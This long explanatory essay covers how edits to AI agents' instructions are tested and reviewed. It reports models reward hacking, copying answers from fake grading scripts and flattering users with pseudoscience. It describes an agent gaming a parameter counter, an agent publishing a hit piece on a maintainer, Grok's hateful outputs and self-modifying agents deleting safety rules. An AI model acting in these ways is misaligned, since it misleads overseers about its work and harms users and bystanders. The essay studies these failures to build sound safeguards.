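With the two categories gone, the executor has no instruction to treat users differently. The remaining lines come from the part of the strategy that dealt with skeptics, and they now apply to everyone. This makes sense in an environment where the users' ideas are wrong or speculative. It would be a poor prompt for a general chatbot, because a user who really is under surveillance would also be told that there is no evidence and that therapy might help. A reviewer who looked only for the exploit could miss this problem.

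The example combines shortening with sanitization, but the experiments ran them separately. After a language model sanitized the prompts, the proxy reward generally fell, the hacking rate fell and the true reward rose. Biddulph and Carroll conclude that sanitization can remove the bad behaviour while preserving legitimate gains, because an optimized prompt usually also contains some honest advice, such as how to find the best answer. They also think a person could do the sanitizing, because there is only one prompt to inspect per run.

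*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a related result with models that were trained. The models had to write an arithmetic expression but could cheat by changing the file that checked it. During training, the researchers added a line to the prompt that pointed to this loophole, a technique called inoculation prompting. Two Qwen models then exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time, but the cheating almost disappeared when the researchers removed the line for testing. So a habit learned through weight updates can also depend on a sentence that people can delete, at least if the researchers knew about the loophole in advance and named it. GEPA has the advantage of being able to find a loophole that nobody has noticed.

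### Leftovers that still cause hacking

In a few cases the sanitizing model deleted the main description of the exploit but left other passages that brought some of it back. Hacking was still below its level with the full prompt, but it didn't stop. Some leftovers were simply sample replies that showed the exploit in use. Others were harder to recognize:

- In the multiple-choice environment, one leftover told the executor that it was "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". With this line in its prompt, the executor more often copied the answer from a hint that looked like such a script.
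- In the sycophancy environment, a leftover asked for jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" (the radio tags used to track goods). An executor that has to use these words tends to support the user's beliefs with pseudoscience.

Biddulph and Carroll think that a careful person could probably spot lines like these because they look odd. That seems right for the jargon, but the line about the grading script is harder to spot because it looks like harmless background unless the reader knows that some questions contain fake grading scripts. An environment's designers can notice this much more easily than an outside reviewer who has only the prompt.

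Wahi describes a case from a production system that would have been even harder for a reviewer to catch. A language-model judge was scoring explanations, and a change to a prompt raised the share that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision in identifying defects, which was its actual job, didn't change. A reviewer would have seen only a preference for certain words, and would have needed a second measurement that didn't depend on the judge to tell that the improvement was false.

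The safest way to check a sanitized prompt is therefore to run it and measure the hacking rate again. Biddulph and Carroll could do this easily because they had built the exploits and knew what to count. A team looking for an unknown exploit cannot measure its rate until someone understands it.

Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce a completely unreadable prompt. Such prompts are possible, though. GCG, a method that searches for prompts using gradients, can find strings of random-looking characters that make a model behave in a particular way. The researchers don't expect an optimizer that is itself a language model to write such prompts unless someone trains it to.

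### Using a trained model as a teacher

GEPA makes a few large changes to a prompt, while reinforcement learning makes many tiny changes to a model's weights, so GEPA may miss strategies that training would find. To help GEPA find them, Biddulph and Carroll first trained a model on the task by reinforcement learning. They then showed GEPA examples of this teacher model's work, which helped it find prompts that earned more reward. This worked even when they hid the teacher's chain of thought, so the method might also suit teachers that don't reason in writing or whose reasoning people can't understand.

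With a teacher, the optimizer can also describe what a particular model has learned. The tools in the previous section try to extract this from weights or activations, or by training a model to report on itself. Here the optimizer only has to observe the model's behavior and write instructions that make another model behave similarly. The description is useful to the extent that the instructions work, which anyone can measure by running them.

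The teacher closed only part of the gap. A reader commenting on the post suggested studying the remainder by comparing the internal activations of the trained model with those of the prompted one and analysing the difference with interpretability tools. If the analysis revealed something important, the optimizer could try to add it to the prompt and repeat the process. The reader argued that this would be safer than training a model against an interpretability tool, which can teach the model to fool the tool, because here the tool would only help to write a more accurate prompt.

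### What the optimized prompts missed

In two of the three environments, no optimized prompt earned as much proxy reward as reinforcement learning. The tasks were designed so that cheating increases this reward, so part of the shortfall may just mean that the prompted models were less effective at cheating. The result is still a reason for caution about replacing training with prompts. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words.

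An optimized prompt can also omit cheating that the model would do anyway. In an early version of Word Chain, the task asked the executor to explain "with a ruthlessly critical eye" how strong each phrase was. Even before any optimization, the executor often wrote no criticism at all. The flawed reward already favoured this behaviour, so the optimizer didn't need to add an instruction for it. Biddulph and Carroll then changed the task to demand as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid, which gave the optimizer honest behaviour to discourage.

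So an optimized prompt shows what had to be added to a particular model to raise its score. If the model cheats from the start, a prompt with no instructions to cheat doesn't show that the model won't, and reviewers have nothing to remove from it. Forbidding cheating in the prompt may not be enough to stop it either. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, with opportunities to cheat, and some cheating continued even when the prompt explicitly forbade it.

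### Replacing training or checking a reward

Developers could use these results to skip reinforcement learning altogether by optimizing a prompt, sanitizing it and deploying the prompted model. This is worthwhile only if the prompt delivers most of the performance that training would, and the evidence on that is mixed. The results from Agrawal and colleagues are encouraging. In *p1* (2026), however, GEPA hardly improved on the base model in competition mathematics and tended to memorize its training problems, although it did well on a test of following instructions. Whether GEPA can replace training seems to depend a lot on the task.

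Better optimizers may help. Biddulph and Carroll proposed training the optimizer itself by reinforcement learning, and *RLPE* (2026) does something similar by training a model to write prompts that improve the performance of a separate task model. But this could weaken the case for legibility. If training rewards a prompt only for its effect on the task model, nothing in the reward favours plain English, and the prompts could drift towards wording that works for reasons no reader can see. Biddulph and Carroll also expect that optimizing whole harnesses would find more strategies than optimizing single prompts. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, however, the version of GEPA that edits code failed to produce a valid candidate in the first phase.

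The other use is to check a reward function before training a model on it, where GEPA's lower reward matters much less. A developer can run GEPA on the environment, read the prompt and fix any exploit it describes. For Hinted MMLU, that would mean removing stray hints from the questions, and for Word Chain, deleting the model's commentary before passing the answer to the grader. Every model later trained in that environment would benefit, even though its weights would still be unreadable. The prompts can also reveal legitimate incentives. The sycophancy prompts often included instructions for the executor to refer skeptical users to mental health professionals, because the reward function had a criterion for suggesting that such users talk to a human.

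A check like this is much better at finding exploits than at ruling them out. The hacking rate can confirm an exploit that the prompt describes. But if the prompt describes none, GEPA may have missed one that reinforcement learning would find, or the executor may have been using one from the start. A reader of the post suggested repeating the optimization with different random seeds to see whether the prompts converge, which would give some idea of how much a single run misses. The executor should also be a model that doesn't already cheat on the task. No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026, and Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that the approach works in realistic training environments, where nobody has planted the exploit in advance.

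## Why reading an instruction does not settle what it will do

Biddulph and Carroll had to rerun their sanitized prompt to discover that a harmless-looking line about a grading script still caused cheating. Instructions that people write themselves can surprise them too. In spring 2026, Anthropic was preparing its coding agent, Claude Code, for a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the team added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and the company released the line with the model on April 16.

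Users were already complaining about Claude Code, partly because of two earlier changes. While investigating, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

The word limit was easy to understand, but nobody could have worked out from reading it how much it would worsen the model's performance, or that the first set of tests would miss the effect. A careful reviewer might have suspected some harm, since Anthropic knew that its model's wordiness helped on hard problems. Effects like this are hard to foresee because they depend on the exact wording, the other instructions, the model and chance.

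### Small changes of wording

Two sentences with nearly the same meaning can have very different effects on a model, though reviewers tend to assume they won't. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave language models the same set of borderline genes and asked for a ranked list of 20, using two prompts that differed slightly in emphasis. Depending on the model, the two lists were almost identical or had very little in common. The lists could differ this much even when each prompt, run repeatedly, gave a very stable list. So a team that runs a new prompt ten times and gets consistent answers still doesn't know what a small rewording would do.

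The researchers acknowledge that the two prompts may have differed slightly in meaning as well as in wording. That doesn't help a reviewer much, because a slight change of emphasis is the kind of edit people approve without checking closely.

Some older results are more extreme. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites findings that small changes in phrasing or labels shifted performance by up to 30%, and that formatting alone shifted it by up to 76 points on some tasks. These are worst cases from earlier models. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are comparatively robust, so most small edits to a current agent's instructions probably do little. But a reviewer can't tell from a diff which edits will have a large effect.

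### Many instructions at once

A long list of rules is hard to follow completely even if the rules don't interfere with each other. Suppose that an agent follows each of $n$ rules with probability $p$, independently of the rest. The probability that it follows all of them is

$$P(\text{all } n) = p^n.$$

If a model has a 98% chance of following each rule, independently of the others, it has an 82% chance of following all of 10 rules and a 36% chance of following all of 50. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Models followed most instructions well one at a time, but they followed all of them together steadily less often as the number grew. Part of the decline was beyond what this calculation predicts, because certain instructions became much harder to follow when combined with others.

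One reason is that rules can conflict as a group even when every pair is compatible. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gives the example of an answer with limits on its total word count, number of sentences and sentence length. With invented figures, an instruction file might ask for at most 100 words, at least 10 sentences and at least 12 words in each sentence. An agent can satisfy any two of these rules but not all three, since 10 sentences of 12 words make 120 words. If a later pull request adds the third rule, the diff shows that rule and a few neighbouring lines, but the other two rules may be 200 lines away.

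*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a test that gave 20 models between 10 and 500 simple rules about which keywords to include. The strongest models' compliance held steady up to a certain number of rules and then declined more sharply. An added line could therefore be harmless in a file with few instructions but reduce compliance in one with many. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), compliance also depends on the order of the instructions and the length of the input, the answer, and the conversation so far.

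The best experiment on real instruction files, however, found none of the expected problems. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which the agent was told to begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment. McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, changed the instruction's position, split the guidance over several files, and in some sessions added a second file that forbade such comments. None of these changes had a detectable effect. The evidence that they had no effect is fairly strong for file length and the contradictory file, and weaker for position and splitting.

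These results may be consistent with the others, because the agent had to obey one simple rule amid a lot of other guidance, whereas the keyword tests required models to satisfy hundreds of rules in a single answer. McMillan also warns that harder instructions can fail in ways this one couldn't. Still, the experiment is a good reason to doubt blanket advice such as "keep the file under 300 lines".

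Compliance did vary with the work itself. It differed by 26.2 percentage points between reorganizing an existing sidebar and building a new analytics page. The odds of compliance also fell by about 5.6% with each additional function in a session, though unevenly, and McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis. A reviewer can't see either influence in an instruction diff, because the diff doesn't include the agent's future tasks.

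### The same text on another model

Anthropic wrote its word-limit instruction for Opus 4.7, but it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The company says that each model behaves slightly differently and that it adjusts the harness before every release. It has since added guidance to its project instruction file that changes meant for one model should apply only to that model.

In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) measured how one prompt edit affected two models. They run an assistant that answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. The assistant often asked users for clarification when it already had enough information to answer, so the team edited its prompt to discourage this. They tested the edit on 288 questions, and ran the old prompt twice to see how much the answers varied when the prompt stayed the same.

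| Out of 288 questions | Model | Old prompt | Old prompt again | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant asked for clarification | Claude Opus 4.8 | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| | GPT-5.6 | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| Assistant failed to ask when it should have | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| | GPT-5.6 | 15 | 17 | 24 |

Compared with the second run of the old prompt, the edit cut clarifying questions by about a fifth with Claude and by nearly half with GPT-5.6. As a side effect, both models more often answered questions that were too vague to answer. A team that had tested only Claude would have had a poor estimate of the edit's effect on GPT-5.6.

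There is less direct evidence about successive versions of the same model. In McMillan's experiment, some sessions with Opus 4.7 ended with a clarifying question and no code. But those sessions also used a newer version of Claude Code, so the model may not be the only reason.

### Improvement or chance

The first two columns of figures in the table come from two runs of the same prompt, yet Claude asked 145 clarifying questions in the first run and 128 in the second. If the team had done only the first run, they would have credited the edit with removing 44 questions (145 minus 101), although the count fell by 17 without any edit.

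This mistake is especially likely when a team chooses its test cases because the agent failed on them. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the agent will do better on the second attempt even if its instructions stay the same. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Jiang and colleagues avoid the mistake by comparing the new prompt's results with those from the rerun of the old prompt, not those from the run they used to choose the cases.

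An overall rate can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. In these experiments, rerunning an unchanged setup altered about a quarter of the individual answers. In one run, 27 of 188 answers changed, but the overall rate moved by only 0.016 because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

The team found the same instability in a second program, which sorts the assistant's failures by cause. Rewording its instructions without changing their meaning changed 9 of 171 classifications in one trial and 11 in another. Only two cases changed both times, so the team couldn't solve the problem by setting aside a few unstable cases. Of the three edits to this program that the team accepted, two raised its agreement with human experts by only three cases out of 150. The team couldn't tell from the total alone whether a gain that small was luck, so they wrote down in advance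 which cases each edit should fix and which it should leave unchanged, and rejected nine other edits.

### What studies of instruction files have found

More than 60,000 public repositories contain project instruction files, according to figures that Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) cite in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They tested whether the files help by giving four agents 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new programming tasks, which they collected from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent worked without a file, with an agent-generated file and, on the 138 new tasks, with the developers' own file.

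The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, but they didn't solve significantly more tasks. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All of these differences could be due to chance, particularly since each agent tried each task only once. The generated files raised costs by 20% or more, and the developers' files by up to 19%. Some later papers, including *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026), cite this study as evidence that instruction files reduce success, but its current version doesn't claim that.

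An agent can follow an instruction exactly without achieving what its author wanted. "Run the full test suite" reliably leads to more testing, but not necessarily to better code. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result for Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 288 runs on real tasks, instruction files made no measurable difference to correctness, though the experiment could only rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 points. The agents failed because they built features badly, which a file about the repository couldn't fix. The tasks on the border between success and failure also differed between agents, which might explain why studies of a single agent disagree.

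Both studies judge a file by whether the finished code passes tests. Many teams write these files for other reasons, such as keeping to a house style. The files may work well for that, since there is evidence that agents follow them.

Reviewers also need to know what an edit is for. Without a stated purpose, they have nothing to compare the new behaviour with, and developers often don't record one. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 software projects. Developers mentioned the prompt change in the commit message (the note that accompanies a saved change) in only 21.9% of cases, and some of those messages were just "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". Some edits made a prompt contradict itself, and the model's responses often didn't match what the developer had intended. The data ends in August 2024, so habits may have improved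 since.

Reading fails in a different way when someone hides text in a file. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) cites research on security risks that enter through instruction files.

### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, twice caused a scandal in 2025 after people changed its instructions or the code that loads them. On May 14 it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized edit that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Whatever the editor intended, the edit also affected answers on other topics. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’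 Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes.

The July case better shows the limits of reading. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that late on July 7, an update to Grok's code unexpectedly restored instructions that xAI had retired. The update was live for 16 hours, and Grok produced the hateful replies that became known as the "MechaHitler" episode. Because the update changed code, a person reviewing the diff may never have seen the instructions it restored.

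xAI then removed passages to find out which ones were responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the company's statement, which names three lines. One told Grok to speak plainly and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and a reviewer might well have questioned it. The others asked Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. These are ordinary requests for a social-media bot. But in a thread that already contained hate speech, reflecting the tone meant adding more of it, and xAI concluded that the wish to be engaging sometimes overrode Grok's core values. This is xAI's own explanation, and the company had an interest in a simple one.

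### The matplotlib agent

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it, and the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Its anonymous operator later came forward and shared SOUL.md, the file that defined the agent's personality. Shambaugh reproduced the file in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog.

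The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not back down when it is right. It also includes an instruction not to be an asshole, and none to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how unremarkable the file is. A reader might have expected the agent to be rude, but would hardly have expected it to research a volunteer and publish an essay against him.

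The file also contains instructions for the agent to update it and tell the user about any changes, so the agent may have written some of the provocative lines itself, though nobody has established this. The operator claims not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech appeared. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a person was only pretending to be an agent. If the agent acted alone, he thinks the operator most likely wrote several lines and the agent added or edited others. A dated record of changes to the file could have settled most of these questions.

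It is also unclear which model wrote the post. The operator switched between several models from different companies, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. The same personality file was therefore given to models that may have responded to it quite differently.

### What a review adds to reading

A sound review of an instruction change starts before the edit, with a written statement of what should improve and what might get worse. The Argonne team counted both the clarifying questions the assistant asked and the vague requests it should have asked about but didn't. If they had counted only the questions, the edit would have looked like an improvement with no drawbacks.

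The reviewer then runs the old instructions at least twice and the new ones at least once, preferably more, on the same tasks. The difference between the old runs shows how much of any improvement could be chance. The reviewer can also test a placebo edit, which changes the text but not what the agent is told to do. Jiang and colleagues recommend this because their edit also changed answers it was not supposed to affect, so they couldn't tell how much of the result came from the instruction itself and how much from changing the prompt at all.

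To find out what a single passage does, a team can remove it and leave everything else in place. If $P$ is the full set of instructions and $\bar S$ is the average score over repeated runs, the contribution of passage $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \bar S(P) - \bar S(P \setminus \{i\}).$$

Removing a passage from the full prompt measures its effect alongside the others. This matters because Anthropic's word limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, and a test of that line in an otherwise empty prompt might have shown nothing. The method fails when two passages each cause the same bad behaviour, because removing either one changes nothing and both appear harmless. Testing every pair would catch this, but a file of 40 passages has 780 pairs, so in practice a team can test only the combinations that look suspicious.

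The tests also have to cover the behaviour the edit affects. Anthropic tested its word limit for weeks and still missed the problem, and more runs of the same tests would only have made the team more confident. The company now promises to run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. For changes that might make the agent less capable, it also plans longer trial periods and gradual releases.

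This kind of testing soon becomes expensive. Removing each of 40 passages in turn, with five runs of each of 100 tasks on two models, takes 40,000 attempts. For much less money, a small team making a one-line edit can run the old file twice and the new file once on a few dozen tasks, and repeat this whenever it changes models. Reading the diff is still the best way to choose those tasks. For example, a reviewer who sees a new rule against asking questions should include some requests that nobody could answer without asking one.

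## Automatic acceptance tests and human approval in self-modifying agents

A team can test each edit to its agent's instructions by hand if it makes one a week, but a self-modifying agent may have its next edit ready within the hour. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance which tests an edit must pass, which edits need a person's approval, and how to undo a bad one. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) sets out unusually explicit rules for this. The Infinity Machine is a research agent that looks for results a program can check, such as shorter quantum circuits, and can edit its own prompts, tools and memory. Ganesan, an independent researcher, applied it to fourteen problems in October 2026 for about $180 in model costs.

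The system consists of a genome, which the agent can edit, and a kernel, which it can't. The genome contains the agent's prompts, tools, skills, a "playbook" of lessons from earlier runs, and the procedure for proposing edits. The kernel contains the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the version history and the budget limits. Anything that would let the agent change its own score belongs in the kernel, to prevent edits that corrupt the tests. The kernel also logs tool calls, so the record of what the agent ran doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

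### The manifest

A round of self-improvement starts when a meta agent reads the records of recent runs and looks for a weakness. It then proposes one bounded edit and attaches a manifest, a structured note with the evidence, the root cause and the predicted fixes. An invented manifest could look like this:

```yaml
edit: retry a failed download once before giving up
files: [tools/fetch.py, prompts/task_agent.md]
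evidence: runs 31, 34 and 40 stopped after one network error
root_cause: the tool treats every network error as final
predicted_fixes: [csv-import, star-catalogue]
at_risk: [quick-lookup]
sign_it_ran: a "second attempt" entry in the tool log
```

The last two lines come from other systems. *HarnessCompass* (2026) requires a list of tasks that the edit might break, and *HarnessX* (2026) requires a trace that must appear in the logs if the edit took effect. Without such a trace, a team could credit a higher score to new code that never ran.

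A manifest is useful mainly because its predictions can be shown to be wrong. Ganesan's kernel compares them with the change in each task's score, and the system uses a meta agent less if its predictions keep failing. *HarnessCompass* uses this kind of comparison to decide which edits to roll back.

A good explanation still isn't evidence that an edit helps. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that a meta agent's edits were rational and well motivated, but a core of hard tasks stayed unsolved. Most of the edits memorized fixes that a competent agent could have rediscovered within a single attempt. *Self-Harness* (2026), which describes a similar loop of proposals and tests, also requires evidence from the agent's behaviour in addition to the proposer's reasons.

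### Two edits and the rules

The kernel first checks which files the edit touches. It rejects any edit that changes more than 12 files or alters a kernel file by a single byte. Then it runs the current version and the candidate on two sets of tasks. Held-in tasks are the ones that developers use to guide improvement, and held-out tasks are kept aside to show whether an improvement carries over. Write $I$ for the held-in score, $O$ for the held-out score and $C$ for the cost, with 0 for the current version and 1 for the candidate. The candidate passes if

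$$I_1 \ge I_0 - 0.03, \qquad O_1 \ge O_0 - 0.03, \qquad C_1 \le 1.5\,C_0.$$

The 0.03 is a noise band, an allowance for scores that vary by chance. If a candidate passes but gains more than 0.3, the system parks it until a person has reviewed it. Here are two invented candidates:

| | Current version | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | | 2 | 5 |
| Held-in score | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
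| Held-out score | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Cost relative to current version | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Outcome | | Activated | Held for a person |

Edit A lowered the score on the held-out tasks by 0.02, which is within the noise band, so the system activates it without human approval. Edit B passes every test, but the system sends it to a person for review because a gain of 0.33 could be a breakthrough or a flaw in the scoring.

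Ganesan had seen such a flaw in one of the research problems, which was to build the smallest possible transformer (the type of network behind language models) that can add two 10-digit numbers. The agent cut its best design from five parameters to one in two and a half minutes by turning four weights into constants, which the counting program did not count. A person reviewing edit B should look for this kind of trick. But the 0.3 rule depends only on the size of a gain, so a loophole that produced a gain of 0.10 would take effect as an ordinary improvement.

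If an accepted edit later causes trouble, the operator can roll the genome back to any earlier generation.

### The one edit that reached the tests

Ganesan reports a single decision under these rules. After 16 research runs, the system had written four pieces of advice into its playbook: don't repeat searches that earlier notes already cover, don't count progress on a substitute measure unless it tracks the real score, try a restricted search for about a minute before committing a large budget, and use the supplied checker. The kernel tested the new playbook once on each of three held-in and two held-out tasks.

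The new version scored 0.944 on the held-in tasks, compared with 0.927 for the old version, and both scored a perfect 1.000 on the held-out tasks. But the cost rose from $2.72 to $5.50, 2.02 times the old cost, and the kernel rejected the edit. The advice had made the agent run more experiments.

The scores are very weak evidence of whether the advice was good. An average gain of 0.017 over three tasks is equivalent to a gain of 0.05 on one of them, and the old version already had full marks on the held-out tasks, so they couldn't have shown any improvement. Ganesan describes the gain as within noise and acknowledges there is no evidence yet that the Infinity Machine improves itself on these problems. All its research results came from the original genome.

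Some of them also depended on edits Ganesan made by hand. For example, he replaced the search strategies for mathematics problems after an unsuccessful session, and the next session produced a better result than any published one. These edits changed the kernel, so they never went through the acceptance tests.

### What a band of 0.03 can detect

Even with many more than five tasks, a band of 0.03 is narrow. Suppose an agent solves 60% of 100 independent tasks. The standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

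$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049.$$

The tests compare two scores, each with its own error. If the two versions work on separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.049 \approx 0.069$, more than twice the width of the band. An edit that has no effect on the success rate would still score at least four tasks lower, and therefore fail, about 31% of the time. An edit that lowers the success rate from 60% to 55% would pass about 41% of the time. To reduce the rate of wrongful failures to 5%, each version would need roughly 1,440 tasks.

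Pairing makes the comparison much more precise. Both versions attempt the same tasks, so it no longer matters whether one of them happened to get easier ones. Only the tasks on which they disagree count. Let $w$ be the share of tasks that only the candidate solves and $\ell$ the share that only the current version solves. With $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{w + \ell - (w-\ell)^2}{n}}.$$

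If the versions disagree on 10 of 100 tasks and neither is better, the standard error with pairing is about 0.032, and 300 tasks would be enough instead of 1,440. Pairing helps less when the agent gives different answers from run to run. In the Argonne experiments described earlier, rerunning an unchanged setup changed about a quarter of the answers. At that rate of disagreement, the paired standard error is 0.05, and the test needs about 750 tasks.

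Running each task several times helps with erratic behaviour. If $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of a task's result from run to run, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the edit's true effect across tasks, and each version attempts every task $k$ times, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{k}\right)}.$$

Four runs instead of one would reduce the 0.05 to 0.025 if the edit had no effect on any task. But extra runs do not reduce $\tau^2$, so if an edit helps with some kinds of task and harms others, the team needs more tasks.

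Ganesan's test used ten runs and cost $8.22. At that price, testing each edit on 300 paired tasks (600 runs) would cost about $490, nearly three times what he spent on the whole six-day project.

### Stricter tests and their blind spot

Many self-improving systems keep an edit whenever the score goes up, without allowing for noise. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that edited their own prompts, with 40 problems as the test set. When the proposals included no large improvement, the agents still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of those edits didn't help on 120 fresh problems. The agents had reused the same few problems so often that some useless edit was bound to raise the score by chance.

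ZayxShawn proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, and the test counts only problems on which the two versions' results differ. Each win for the edited version multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each loss halves it. The system accepts the edit once the stake reaches 20, which takes eight straight wins, or ten wins if there is one loss. A useless edit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the program checks the stake. This limit applies to each edit separately, so an agent that tries 100 useless edits could still accept about five. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead divides one error budget over an unlimited series of edits, but does not prove that the whole system is safe.

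An edit can also raise an agent's average score while breaking tasks the agent could already do. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual rule let through edits that broke up to 42.8% of those tasks. Its alternative counts wins and losses task by task. If an edit made no difference, eight wins and no losses would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time, so an edit with that result can pass. Five wins and three losses, or better, would happen 36% of the time, so the current version stays. The system can also cap the share of solved tasks that an edit may break.

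Strict tests also reject many good edits. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) reports that a paired test on 40 tasks accepted an edit with a real gain of 0.075 only 8% of the time.

So and colleagues also found that better statistics can make agents less safe. They gave agents several overlapping safety rules and let the system propose deleting them one at a time. As long as one effective rule remained, deleting another caused almost no measurable harm, so the tests compared the two versions on task success alone. In a simulated computer service, one rule told the agent to ask an item's owner before deleting it, which lowered the agent's success rate by 0.15. All six agents kept enough rules to stay safe with 20 tasks per test, but all six lost that protection with 40, because the larger test correctly detected that deleting the rule raised the success rate.

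So and colleagues recommend freezing the safety text, which in Ganesan's system would mean moving it into the kernel. Another remedy is to remove the remaining safeguards one at a time during testing and check whether the agent still behaves safely.

### Edits that start with an expert's reasons

People do much more of the work in AskALCF, Argonne's support assistant. Jiang and colleagues improved the program that sorts the assistant's failures by cause, and every edit began with a human reviewer. Domain scientists looked at individual answers along with the evidence, the program's diagnosis and an AI judge's opinion. They could accept the diagnosis, or correct it and write down why. If a reviewer left a case unanswered, the system recorded it as uncertain, not approved.

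An expert's correction shows that the program made a mistake, and the written reason suggests what to change. For example, if an expert writes, "The user didn't say which supercomputer, so the assistant should have asked," a developer can turn this into a stricter rule about missing details and test it on the cases listed in advance for that edit.

Jiang and colleagues accepted three such edits and rejected nine. One accepted edit let the AI judge overrule the program, but only when the diagnosis rested on one of seven rules whose evidence the judge could check for itself. This corrected nine diagnoses without making any correct ones wrong. The other two accepted edits improved how the program decides whether the assistant had enough information and whether it should have asked a question. Most of the rejected edits were meant to change the judge's conclusions without changing the evidence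 available to it.

The program's agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of 150 cases. On the 52 cases not used to design the edits, it rose from 35 to 40. This gain is fairly convincing if the edits corrected five cases and broke none, since that would happen by chance only 3% of the time. If they corrected ten and broke five, the probability of a result at least that good by chance is 15%. The expert labels are also less reliable than the totals suggest, because about two thirds of the cases had a label from only one expert.

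The assistant answers questions in its web chat without human review. But support staff approve every ticket reply before sending it, and no edit to the assistant takes effect without human approval. The system can draft a documentation change and submit it for review, much like a pull request, but its account has no permission to merge, and the designated owners must approve the change.

By November 2026, no documentation change had gone through this process, and the team had tested its repairs only offline. In one test, the assistant received a new page about AI coding tools that the content owner had approved. Its use of the relevant facts rose from 0.070 to 0.202. With an unrelated page of the same length, the figure was 0.060, which rules out the possibility that any extra text would have helped. But the team put the page directly into the assistant's input, so the test doesn't show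 that the assistant would have found it.

The prompt edit described earlier cut unnecessary questions but also some necessary ones. Good changes outnumbered bad ones by about four to one. Statistics can't determine whether that trade is good for the people who use the supercomputers, and Jiang and colleagues left the decision to experts.

### Rolling back by replay

Restoring an old prompt file doesn't restore the agent as it was, because the agent may have written notes and made plans under the new prompt. ActiveGraph, the software in which Nakajima logs every rule change with its author and cause, deals with this by treating the log as the only authoritative record. The program can add events to the log but can't alter old ones. It computes the agent's current state $G_t$ by applying the events in order:

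$$G_t = \text{apply}(G_{t-1}, e_t).$$

Suppose event 400 in a run of 600 changed one of the agent's rules. To recover the state from before the change, a developer replays the first 399 events. The replay makes no new calls to the language model because the log contains every earlier reply, filed under a code computed from the exact request.

In strict mode, the program reruns the agent's components and stops at the first event that differs from the log. For example, a component with a hidden dependence on the clock would work the first time but fail when rerun. In permissive mode, the program calls the model again if someone has edited a prompt.

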